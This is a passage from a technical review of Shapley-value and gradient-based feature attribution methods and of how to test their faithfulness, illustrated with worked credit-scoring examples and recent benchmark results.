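Covert and Lee also proposed pairing each subset the analyst evaluates with its complement, the set of all other features. This lowered the variance for the same number of evaluations, but for years nobody had a general explanation of why it works so well. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) provide one in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function is the sum of an *odd* part, half the difference between a subset's value and its complement's, and an *even* part, the average of the two. They prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part.

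| Known features | $v$ | $v$ of the complement | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the odd column of the product, adding $x_1$ raises the value by 4 whether it comes first (−3 to 1) or second (−1 to 3), and adding $x_2$ raises it by 2 either way. In the even column, adding $x_1$ lowers the value by 2 if it comes first and raises it by 2 if it comes second, so the two changes cancel. The two orders therefore differ only in the even part, which does not affect the attributions. Evaluating subsets in pairs lets the regression separate the two parts and remove the even one.

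Pairing also works for order sampling, because reversing an order visits exactly the complements. In the product example, one order and its reverse give the exact values, 4 and 2. More generally, Fumagalli and colleagues cite an earlier proof that paired KernelSHAP is exact whenever features interact only two at a time. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the paired estimates follow a normal distribution in large samples, which analysts need for confidence intervals.

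Pairing doesn't always help. It halves the number of independent subsets in the sample, and interactions among three or more features still cause error. But on every data set where Fumagalli and colleagues compared the two, with 10,000 evaluations each, paired sampling did better than unpaired.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the value function, and whatever the model can't fit becomes noise. LeverageSHAP (2025) keeps the linear model but samples every subset size equally often. Most newer estimators fit something more flexible. RegressionMSR (2025) fits boosted decision trees to the sampled values and then corrects for what the trees miss. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues built on their theorem, also fits boosted trees, but only to identify which interactions matter. It then runs a regression on the single features and those interactions, leaving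 out every term that belongs to the even part.

They compared these methods with order sampling on 30 predictions per data set, using 74 to 115 evaluations per feature. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of order sampling's.

| Data (features) | Order sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14) | 100 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 100 | 29 | 273 | 4 |
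| Health survey (79) | 100 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Crime rates (101) | 100 | 28 | 21 | 5 |

Order sampling would need about 20 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP on the crime data, because its squared error falls only as $1/M$. RegressionMSR's result on the breast cancer data shows that a flexible fit can also be poor.

With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP can't fit its regression and uses only the boosted trees. Its computing time also grows with the cube of the number of evaluations. A fixed design that assumes no interactions among five or more features did even better than OddSHAP on most of the tree models. The same design was less accurate than plain order sampling on the film reviews, where the model is a neural network. Fumagalli and colleagues found that these interactions are negligible in trees but not in deep networks.

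All of these methods fix their sampling plan before any results are available. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the values observed so far to choose the next pair of subsets. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of each untried subset along with its uncertainty, and evaluates the pair expected to be most informative about the Shapley values. An earlier version was accurate but took up to 23 hours to reach 2,048 evaluations. ShapleyOG models only the odd part and refits the Gaussian process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. These changes made it 233 to 1,634 times faster than the earlier version, with about the same accuracy on average.

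On 14 problems with 14 to 111 features, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP. Other methods beat it on a few of the smaller problems. Whether ShapleyOG saves time depends on how slow the model is, because choosing the subsets takes about a minute for 2,048 evaluations and around a quarter of an hour for 8,192 on the larger problems. Rundel and colleagues calculated total times for several assumed times per evaluation. OddSHAP was quicker when each evaluation took a hundredth of a second, and ShapleyOG was quicker when each took a tenth of a second or more. Few credit models take a tenth of a second to score one applicant, but an evaluation that averages over 1,000 baseline applicants could easily take longer than that.

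### Methods for trees and neural networks

An analyst with access to a model's internals can often compute attributions without sampling. Chen and colleagues, among others, build on three such methods to pass attributions from one model to another in systems of several models.

**TreeSHAP** computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles. Suppose a tree predicts a repayment probability of 0.7 for applicants without a missed payment, 0.6 for those with a missed payment and a long credit history, and 0.3 for those with a missed payment and a short history. The explained applicant has a missed payment and a short history, while the baseline applicant has no missed payment and a long history. A mixture of the two reaches a given leaf only if it takes certain features from the explained applicant and certain others from the baseline. The Shapley formula then gives each of these features a fixed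 share of the leaf's output, positive if the feature must come from the explained applicant and negative if it must come from the baseline.

| Leaf | Output | A mixture reaches it when | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.7 | Missed payment unknown | −0.70 | 0 |
| Missed payment, long history | 0.6 | Missed payment known, history unknown | +0.30 | −0.30 |
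| Missed payment, short history | 0.3 | Both known | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Total | | | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The totals sum to −0.40, which is 0.3 − 0.7. Sarpong and Commey give the running time as proportional to $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each and depth $D$, so it grows with the number of leaves rather than the number of subsets. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, this is about 80,000 steps, compared with about a billion subsets for 30 features.

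The example uses TreeSHAP's *interventional* setting, which computes the marginal value function against the baseline applicants the analyst supplies. The *path-dependent* setting needs no baseline. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way, which approximates the conditional value function. A company that has agreed to the marginal specification needs the interventional setting.

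**Integrated Gradients** is for models with a gradient, such as neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in 2017. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the explained case $x$ and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the product, the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 2 as it rises from 1 to 3. Since $x_1$ changes by 2, its attribution is 4. The gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 1, so the attribution for $x_2$ is 2. These are also the Shapley values, but the two methods often give different results. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓, while the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Both pairs sum to 1, as efficiency requires.

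The software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each requiring one gradient. The analyst can check the attributions against the total. If the analyst takes ten steps on the product and uses the gradient at the start of each, the attributions are 3.8 and 1.8. Their sum is 0.4 short of the total, which shows that the steps are too coarse. The method does not work for tree models, because their output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the splits.

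**DeepLIFT** also explains neural networks, but it compares only the two ends of the line and doesn't use the points between them. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. DeepLIFT's *rescale rule* first calculates how much each input contributes to the change in the sum. It then multiplies every contribution by the same ratio, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in the sum.

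For a unit that computes $\max(0,\; 3x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, again at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 1), the sum rises from −2 to 6, with 6 of the rise due to $x_1$ and 2 due to $x_2$. The output rises from 0 to 6, so the rule multiplies each contribution by 6/8, giving attributions of 4.5 and 1.5. They sum to the change in output, as the rule guarantees. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as this rule for any single unit of this kind.

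However, the Shapley values for the unit are 5 and 1. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP, which builds on the rescale rule, as exact for networks of linear and $\max(0, \cdot)$ layers with a single baseline. This unit is a counterexample. The rule also needs a convention for when the inputs' effects cancel, because the sum then doesn't change and the ratio is 0/0. Chen and colleagues set the ratio to 0, so every input to the unit gets an attribution of 0, even if two of them had large and opposite effects.

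### Choosing a method

The analyst's access to the model rules out most attribution methods. The choice among the rest depends on the number of features, how long each evaluation takes, and whether anyone will need to add up the attributions.

| Situation | Method | Cost for one explained case | Sums to the change in output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only finished scores available | None: ask the model's owner for attributions | – | – |
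| Tree ensemble, with access to the trees | TreeSHAP, interventional setting | No sampling; one pass per baseline applicant | Yes |
| Neural network, with access to gradients | Integrated Gradients | One gradient per step, per baseline applicant | Yes, with enough steps |
| Neural network, with access to every layer | Rescale rule | One pass forward and one back, per baseline applicant | Yes |
| Can run the model, up to about 12 features | Exact Shapley values | At most 4,096 evaluations | Yes |
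| Can run the model, more features | Paired KernelSHAP or OddSHAP | About 100 evaluations per feature | Yes |
| As above, but 0.1 seconds or more per evaluation | ShapleyOG | A few hundred to a few thousand evaluations | Not built in: check |
| Effect of resetting one feature is the whole question | Leave-one-out | $d + 1$ evaluations | No |
| Short list of influential features is enough | LIME | About 5,000 model runs | No |

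A company should avoid the last two rows if its attributions will be used to explain a larger system, such as a bank's. The shares in those rows add up to the wrong total, so the bank can't use them to divide up a change in its own output.

The size of the baseline often affects computing time more than the choice of estimator does. At 100 evaluations per feature, a credit model with 30 features needs about 3,000 evaluations. Each evaluation runs the model once per baseline applicant, so the 1,000 applicants in the specification require three million runs, or 50 minutes per refusal at a thousandth of a second each. Reducing the baseline to 100 applicants cuts this to five minutes, which may be sensible, but only if the fraud company and the bank use the same 100 applicants.

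## Testing whether attributions describe the component

The credit company's attributions now sum to the right total and barely change between runs, but neither property shows that they describe its model. A program that printed 6 and 0 for every input would be repeatable and have the right total for the product $x_1x_2$. For better evidence, an analyst has to compare the attributions with something else the model does. Many tests do this, but most rest on assumptions that can favour one attribution method over another.

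### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test starts from the explained case and replaces the features one at a time with fill-in values, beginning with the largest attribution. The analyst records the output after each replacement and averages the results. If the attributions identify the influential features, the output falls early and the average is low. An insertion test starts from the fill-in values and restores the features in the same order, so a high average is good. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important features first gives the same outputs as deleting the least important first, in reverse order.

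For the product at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 1), deleting $x_1$ first gives outputs of 6, 0 and 0, which average 2. Deleting $x_2$ first gives 6, 2 and 0, which average 2.67. The lower average correctly favors ranking $x_1$ first. But leave-one-out (6 and 4), the simplified LIME (4.67 and 2.67) and the Shapley methods (4 and 2) all rank $x_1$ first, so they get the same score. A good deletion score supports the order of the features but not the sizes of their attributions, which a bank needs if it wants to combine attributions from several companies.

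The choice of fill-in can also determine which method scores better. For example, the linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 8 at (1, 5). One method ranks features by coefficient times value (3 and 5) and puts $x_2$ first. Another ranks them by coefficient alone (3 and 1) and puts $x_1$ first. The table gives the outputs and their average under two fill-ins.

| Ranking | Replace with zero | Lower by half a unit |
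|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ first (coefficient times value) | 8, 3, 0: average **3.67** | 8, 7.5, 6: average 7.17 |
| $x_1$ first (coefficient alone) | 8, 5, 0: average 4.33 | 8, 6.5, 6: average **6.83** |

Even for a very simple model, which method gets the better deletion score depends on the fill-in, the value that replaces a deleted feature. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. When the fill-in is zero, Integrated Gradients and other methods that take the feature's value into account get the best possible deletion score. When the fill-in is the original value plus random noise, methods that report the gradient alone get the best score.

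They also scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the same image network and 11 fill-ins. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the fill-in. The same happens with text. *Double Trouble* (2021) examines a method that measures a word's importance by replacing it with words suggested by a language model, BERT. On film reviews, where a lower deletion score is better, this method scored 0.492 when the test also used BERT's replacements, and a simpler method that drops the word scored 0.507. Under the ordinary deletion test, the simpler method did better, scoring 0.424 against 0.473. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) reports a similar bias on images of handwritten digits, where filling in with zeros favoured the explanation that also used default values.

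Insertion rankings changed much less in the photograph experiment, but this may not make insertion the better test. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images so heavily altered that the network treated them as unlike its training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that still looked normal to the network. The insertion rankings may have been stable only because, with every fill-in, the test started from a strange image and gave the highest score to whichever method made it look normal soonest.

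A good fill-in would remove information while keeping the input realistic, and none of the existing ones did both. Filling gaps with a generative model can fail to remove information. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model would replace the snow with more snow, and the network would lose no information. For each network, Picard and colleagues instead construct a fill-in image that sets the activations before the final layer to zero. This balanced the two goals better than the other fill-ins but did not fully achieve both.

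It makes sense for the credit company to replace deleted feature values with values from the agreed set of baseline applicants. A deletion test then checks whether the attributions answer the question in the specification. Chen and colleagues ran such a test for men aged 62 to 75 and a similar one for their home-loan system. The company should not use the result to claim that its method is better than one with a different baseline.

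### Infidelity

Infidelity tests the sizes as well as the order. The analyst resets a random group of features $R$, adds up their attributions, and compares the sum with the actual fall in output. For attributions in the units of the output, a simple version is

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-R})\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $x_{-R}$ is the explained case with the features in $R$ reset to the baseline. Lower is better. The product has three possible groups.

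| Attributions | Reset $x_1$: output falls by 6 | Reset $x_2$: output falls by 4 | Reset both: output falls by 6 | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (6, 4) | Predicts 6 | Predicts 4 | Predicts 10 | 5.33 |
| Shapley (4, 2) | Predicts 4 | Predicts 2 | Predicts 6 | 2.67 |

The Shapley values have the lowest infidelity if the three groups are equally likely. If the analyst resets only one feature at a time, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 4. The distribution of groups therefore matters as much as the fill-in. KernelSHAP chooses its attributions by minimising this same error under its own weights, with the total fixed, so a test that used those weights would decide the comparison in its favour in advance. Low infidelity does show that the attributions predict the effects of the particular resets in the test.

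### Removing features and retraining

A model may perform badly on altered inputs because the alteration removed information or because the model wasn't trained on similar inputs. Retraining is meant to distinguish these causes. The analyst computes attributions for every record, replaces the top-ranked features in each one, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the top-ranked features carry information about the outcome.

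Deleting a feature and retraining the model measures how well the remaining features can predict the target. This is a property of the data, and the original model may not have used all of the data. Suppose the model outputs $x_1$ and ignores an exact copy, $x_2$. Marginal attributions of 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ describe this model correctly. If the analyst deletes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model uses $x_2$ and performs just as well, so the correct attributions appear to be wrong.

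The pattern of deletions can also reveal the answer. If most refused applicants have their missed-payment column blanked and most approved ones have their income column blanked, a new model can tell the groups apart by which column is blank. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found this kind of leak in image tests that replace pixels with a fixed average value. A network trained to spot the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes. The paper proposes estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding noise, which makes the deletions harder to detect.

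### Models with known answers

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by building a model whose workings are known. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides data sets paired with neural networks whose weights were set by hand, so the correct attributions can be worked out from the design. It also runs the same tests on networks trained in the usual way, with three hidden layers of 100 units, and compares six types of method, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients.

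Setting the weights by hand matters because a trained network may not have learned the process that generated its data, in which case correct attributions would reflect the network's mistakes. But hand-built networks are simple, so a method that passes tests on them may still fail on a credit model with hundreds of trees.

Even when the model is known, the correct attribution depends on the baseline. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) generate data from $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, where $X_2$ has a mean of 2. The effect of $X_2$ averages 2 when measured from zero and 0 when measured from its mean. Both values are correct, so a benchmark that accepts only one would penalize a method for using a different baseline.

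Some benchmarks use a linear model's coefficients as the right answer for every case, then check only whether the attributions match their order and signs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney et al., 2026) objects that this is too coarse. Any explanation would get the same score against a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 as against one with 0.5 and 0.3, although the first model relies much more heavily on its first feature.

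### Randomising the model

An attribution that describes a model should change when somebody scrambles the model. Picard and colleagues summarise the original version of this check, in which researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, step by step, and recomputed the attributions. The researchers also trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing real to learn. The checks found image methods whose attributions depended on the picture and not on the network. Tree ensembles have no weights to scramble, but the credit company could shuffle the repayment outcomes in its training data, retrain, and see whether the attributions change.

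Failing this test is serious, but passing it is only a minimal requirement. Leave-one-out and the Shapley methods use only the model's outputs, so thoroughly scrambling the weights will normally change the attributions from both, yet the two still give different attributions for the product. An apparent failure also needs checking if the baseline is zero, because a feature with a very large value may keep a large attribution under almost any weights.

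### Repeat runs and nearby cases

Rerunning LIME or KernelSHAP with a new seed shows the sampling error, but rerunning interventional TreeSHAP with a fixed baseline provides no new information, because the calculation has no random step and returns the same numbers even if the specification is wrong. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tried SHAP and LIME as inputs to a fairness audit and found that SHAP gave more stable results.

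Other stability tests change the explained case slightly. *VARSHAP* (2025) uses three common measures. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions within a small distance of the case. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of the change in the attributions to the change in the input. Relative input stability is a similar ratio of proportional changes.

These measures reward smoothness whether or not the model is smooth. In the small repayment tree, an applicant with a missed payment and a short history had attributions of −0.25 and −0.15. If her history were just long enough to count as long, the output would jump from 0.3 to 0.6, and the correct attributions would become −0.10 and 0. A method that gave nearly equal attributions on either side of the line would look more stable and describe the tree less well. (Attributions can also change when a company retrains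 its model, which is a separate problem.)

### Recent benchmark results

Many benchmarks reduce faithfulness to a single number. The Faithfulness Estimate, one of five measures in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), scores attributions from −1 to 1 by comparing them with how the prediction changes when features are changed. Whether 0.6 is a good result depends on the score that random attributions would get.

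*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME with random attributions. In three benchmark results for one neural network, each averaged over ten seeds, random attributions scored 0.56 to 0.65 for faithfulness, SHAP 0.62 to 0.86, and LIME 0.66 to 0.79. In the weakest result, SHAP's 0.62 ± 0.08 was statistically hard to distinguish from the 0.56 ± 0.06 of random attributions. The real methods were also hard to distinguish from one another on the ranking-based measures, because their confidence intervals largely overlapped.

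*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a different measure, on which random attributions scored about 0. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well. Across such a set, SHAP scored between 0.58 and 0.66 on California house prices but only 0.20 to 0.35 on wine quality, which the models predict from 11 correlated chemical measurements. A company therefore can't assume that a good published score will carry over to its own data.

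*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP on 116 features extracted from a language model's internal activity. It compares SHAP attributions from classifiers that used those features as inputs with the effects of changing the features directly. For importance regardless of sign, the correlation was 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network. For direction, the correlations were slightly negative and not statistically significant. The linear classifier's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. In this test, SHAP was somewhat useful for finding features that mattered, but no use for predicting the direction of their effects.

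Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that avoids artificial inputs altogether. It works as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest attributions for one case, ignoring sign.
2. Find the $k$ real records closest to that case on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for those records.
4. Repeat for every case and report how often the prediction is right.

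A developer can build a model that decides by race or sex but makes SHAP or LIME report a harmless feature as the most important. Rawal and colleagues used ten combinations of such models and data sets, which included German credit records and two criminal-justice data sets. For each combination, they wrote explanations by hand, some that correctly ranked the protected feature first and others that ranked a harmless one first. AXE scored the correct explanation higher all ten times. A test that alters the supposedly important features failed to do so three times, and one that alters the supposedly unimportant features failed seven times. On the credit data, with a model designed to make LIME give a false explanation, AXE scored the correct explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68, whereas the test on important features scored them 0.03 and 0.15.

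The result is impressive but narrow, because the researchers tested their own measure on models that used a single feature, with explanations that contained a single important feature. AXE also measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, which can differ from whether the model uses the feature. If the model uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ is an exact, unused copy, the nearest records are the same for both, so AXE gives a perfect score to an explanation that credits $x_2$. AXE therefore suits the conditional question better than the marginal one.

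For the same reason, AXE can distinguish two models only if their outputs on real records differ. Rawal and colleagues intend this, because they think explanations should ignore how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. An auditor who wants to know which of two duplicate columns a model uses needs another test.

### What attributions cannot reveal about nearby behaviour

Even if the attributions pass every test the company can run, an applicant may want to know something they don't contain, such as whether a higher value of some feature would help her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a strict limit on what she can infer from them.

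Their theorem fixes an explained case, a feature, a baseline and a range around the feature's current value. The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has within that range, for example whether its output rises or falls. The theorem assumes that the feature can take values beyond the range and that the baseline gives such values some probability. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes every model that has either behaviour inside the range and continues outside it in two linear pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

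Take any method that is complete (the property called efficiency above) and linear, and any rule for guessing the behaviour from its attributions. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the rule correctly identifies that behaviour. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second behaviour. A coin flip has ½ for each, and the rule offers no better guarantee.

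An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the applicant's value is 5 and the baseline is 0. Any efficient method must give the feature an attribution of $f(5) - f(0)$. One model's output rises steadily from 0.4 at 0 to 0.6 at 5 and keeps rising. Another's rises from 0.4 at 0 to 0.8 at 4, then falls, passing through 0.6 at 5. The attribution is +0.2 for both models, but the applicant is asking about the slope at 5, and a higher value would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second.

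The linearity condition here requires that, if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy it. Conditional Shapley values don't, because they give ½ to an unused copy of a feature. The theorem limits what a user can conclude from methods that satisfy both properties, and such methods exist. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread it when they describe it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

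The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether attributions do better on typical models. They prove that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time, given a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 cases per data set, they varied each sampled feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output.

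In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the networks may have learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method was close to chance. These results are a good reason not to advise an applicant based on the sign of a Shapley value, but they aren't a reason to avoid using Shapley values to divide the difference between her output and the baseline's among the features.

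### An irrelevant feature with the largest attribution

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva show that the largest attribution can go to an irrelevant feature, meaning one that belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Their example is a model with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of the first three features are 1, and 0 otherwise.

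The explained case is (1, 1, 1, 1), where the output is 0. The first three features guarantee that output, because all three are 1 and a nonzero output requires exactly two of them to be 1. They are the only minimal set that guarantees it, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. The Shapley value function, however, averages over unknown features, here with 0 and 1 equally likely.

| How many of the first three are known | Average output, $x_4$ unknown | Average output, $x_4$ known | Increase |
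|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, $x_4$ is equally likely to be in each of these four positions, so its Shapley value is the average increase, 11/64 or about 0.17. The relevant features get about −0.12 each. The irrelevant feature, $x_4$, has the largest attribution, and its positive sign suggests that it pushes the output towards 1, although changing it would leave the output at 0. A single baseline of zeros does not help, since it gives attributions of 0.25 for $x_4$ and −0.08 for each of the others.

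In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva had earlier proved that such functions exist for every number of features from four upwards. The proof does not establish how often they arise in practice. For ten features, it guarantees that some irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at least $2^{247} - 1$ of the $2^{1024}$ possible yes-or-no functions. The researchers say that their bounds are loose, and they leave the distribution of such functions to future work.

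The machine-learning conference NeurIPS did not accept the paper in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend that readers consult the public reviews. The natural reply is that the Shapley value and relevance measure different things. Relevance concerns the output once the first three features are known, while the Shapley value also counts situations in which some of them are unknown, and in those situations $x_4$ makes a difference.

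### When an explanation adds information

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) considers what a reader learns about a model from one explanation. The reader starts with a class of models that might include the real one, such as all decision trees. The model's output for one applicant rules out the trees that give her a different output, and the explanation then rules out the trees that would have a different explanation.

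An explanation that rules out some models is informative only if the remaining class is less complex. Günther and colleagues measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the models in a class can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative for those with small gradients and little curvature.

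The standard is demanding because it concerns knowledge of the whole model. An uninformative explanation can still be a true statement about one applicant and one baseline. The result suggests that the credit company could easily improve its explanations by disclosing the depth of its trees along with the attributions. Günther and colleagues also suggest certifying that an explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant, which would tell her more than an explanation of a single point.

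### Running the model on the question itself

Often the company can skip the inference from attributions and run the model on the question it wants to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues work out the cost for one such question, whether a model responds to a feature at all within a given range. The method tries $n$ random values of the feature and looks for a change in the output. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the range has width $\delta$, and a change of at least $\varepsilon$ counts as a response, the method never raises a false alarm and detects a real response with probability

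$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs detect a response 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. That is far fewer than the three million needed for one set of attributions with 1,000 baseline applicants.

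The right test depends on the question, so the company should write the question down first.

| Question about a refused applicant | Test |
|---|---|
| Would a different value of this feature raise her score? | Run the model at several realistic values, keeping her other features fixed |
| Does the model respond to this feature for her at all? | Run it at random values across the range of interest |
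| Do these facts guarantee the refusal? | Keep them fixed, vary everything else and look for an approval |
| Which features account for the gap between her and the baseline applicants? | Compute Shapley values with the agreed baseline, then check them against a much longer run |

In the third test, a single approval would disprove a guarantee, but finding none doesn't prove it unless the company has tried every combination. Only the fourth question requires attributions. The bank needs that question answered if it wants to trace its own output back through the credit score, but it receives only finished scores, so it has to rely on the credit company to run the test.

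## When methods or retrained models disagree

The credit company may explain one refusal with two methods and get two different lists of reasons. It may also retrain its model and see the reasons change even though the accuracy doesn't. Neither result alone shows that any of the attributions are wrong. Each possible cause needs its own check: the methods may measure different things, one of them may have a large sampling error, they may divide attribution among correlated features differently, or the retrained model may really work differently.

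### Measuring agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, the interviewees meant different top features, a different order, different signs, or a different order between two features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought attribution sizes were not comparable across methods.

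The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain a refusal with four features, ranked by size regardless of sign. Tenure is how long the applicant has been in her job.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income −0.30 | Debt −0.25 |
| 2 | Age −0.20 | Income −0.20 |
| 3 | Debt +0.10 | Tenure +0.15 |
| 4 | Tenure +0.05 | Age −0.05 |

The first four measures below use only the top $k$ features, here the top three. The last two use whichever features the analyst selects, here all four.

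| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ found in both lists | 2/3 (income, debt) |
| Rank agreement | Share found in both lists at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share found in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 (income) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share found in both lists with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0 |
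| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 3/6 |

A feature agreement of 2/3 is the lowest possible here, because any two lists of three features out of four share at least two. Random lists share $k/d$ of their entries on average, which is 3/4 here. Random rankings have an average rank agreement of $1/d$, a pairwise agreement of ½ and a rank correlation of 0. Methods A and B do no better than random rankings with random signs on any of the six measures.

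Like deletion tests, the six measures don't check the sizes of the attributions, so two methods can both score perfectly and still disagree. For the product $x_1x_2$, leave-one-out and the Shapley methods score 1 on all six, although their attributions have different totals.

### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and three other methods that use gradients. The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. SmoothGrad averages that slope over noisy copies of the case, and Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the feature's value.

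| Data | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal defendants), neural network | 7 | For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, negative rank correlations on several defendants |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 20 | Lower rank agreement than on COMPAS |
| News sentences | About 44 words | Rank correlation with other methods of 0.4–0.6 for LIME and 0.2–0.4 for KernelSHAP |
| Photographs, divided into regions | Regions | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP |
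| Photographs, by pixel | Pixels | Rank correlation of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad |

Sarpong and Commey say the study found median rank correlations below 0.5. The study reports no such median, and its results vary too much for one to be useful.

Some of the variation in agreement comes from the number of features. On COMPAS, the researchers measured feature agreement on the top five of seven features, so it could not fall below 0.6. They suggest that German Credit shows more disagreement because it has more features. This is consistent with the rank agreement expected from random rankings, which is 1/7 on average for COMPAS and 1/20 for German Credit. Sampling error explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers added samples until the attributions settled, and on COMPAS they computed the Shapley values exactly.

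They also surveyed practitioners about which explanation they would rely on. The paper reports 24 participants in its introduction and 25 in its account of the survey, about half of them academics. Each saw five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient × Input in 7%. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, their own intuition about the features, and the popularity of LIME and SHAP for tabular data.

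The paper is best known for finding that, of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) described arbitrary rules for resolving them or no way of doing so. The other two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small to establish how common the problem is, but the answers show that experienced users often have no good procedure.

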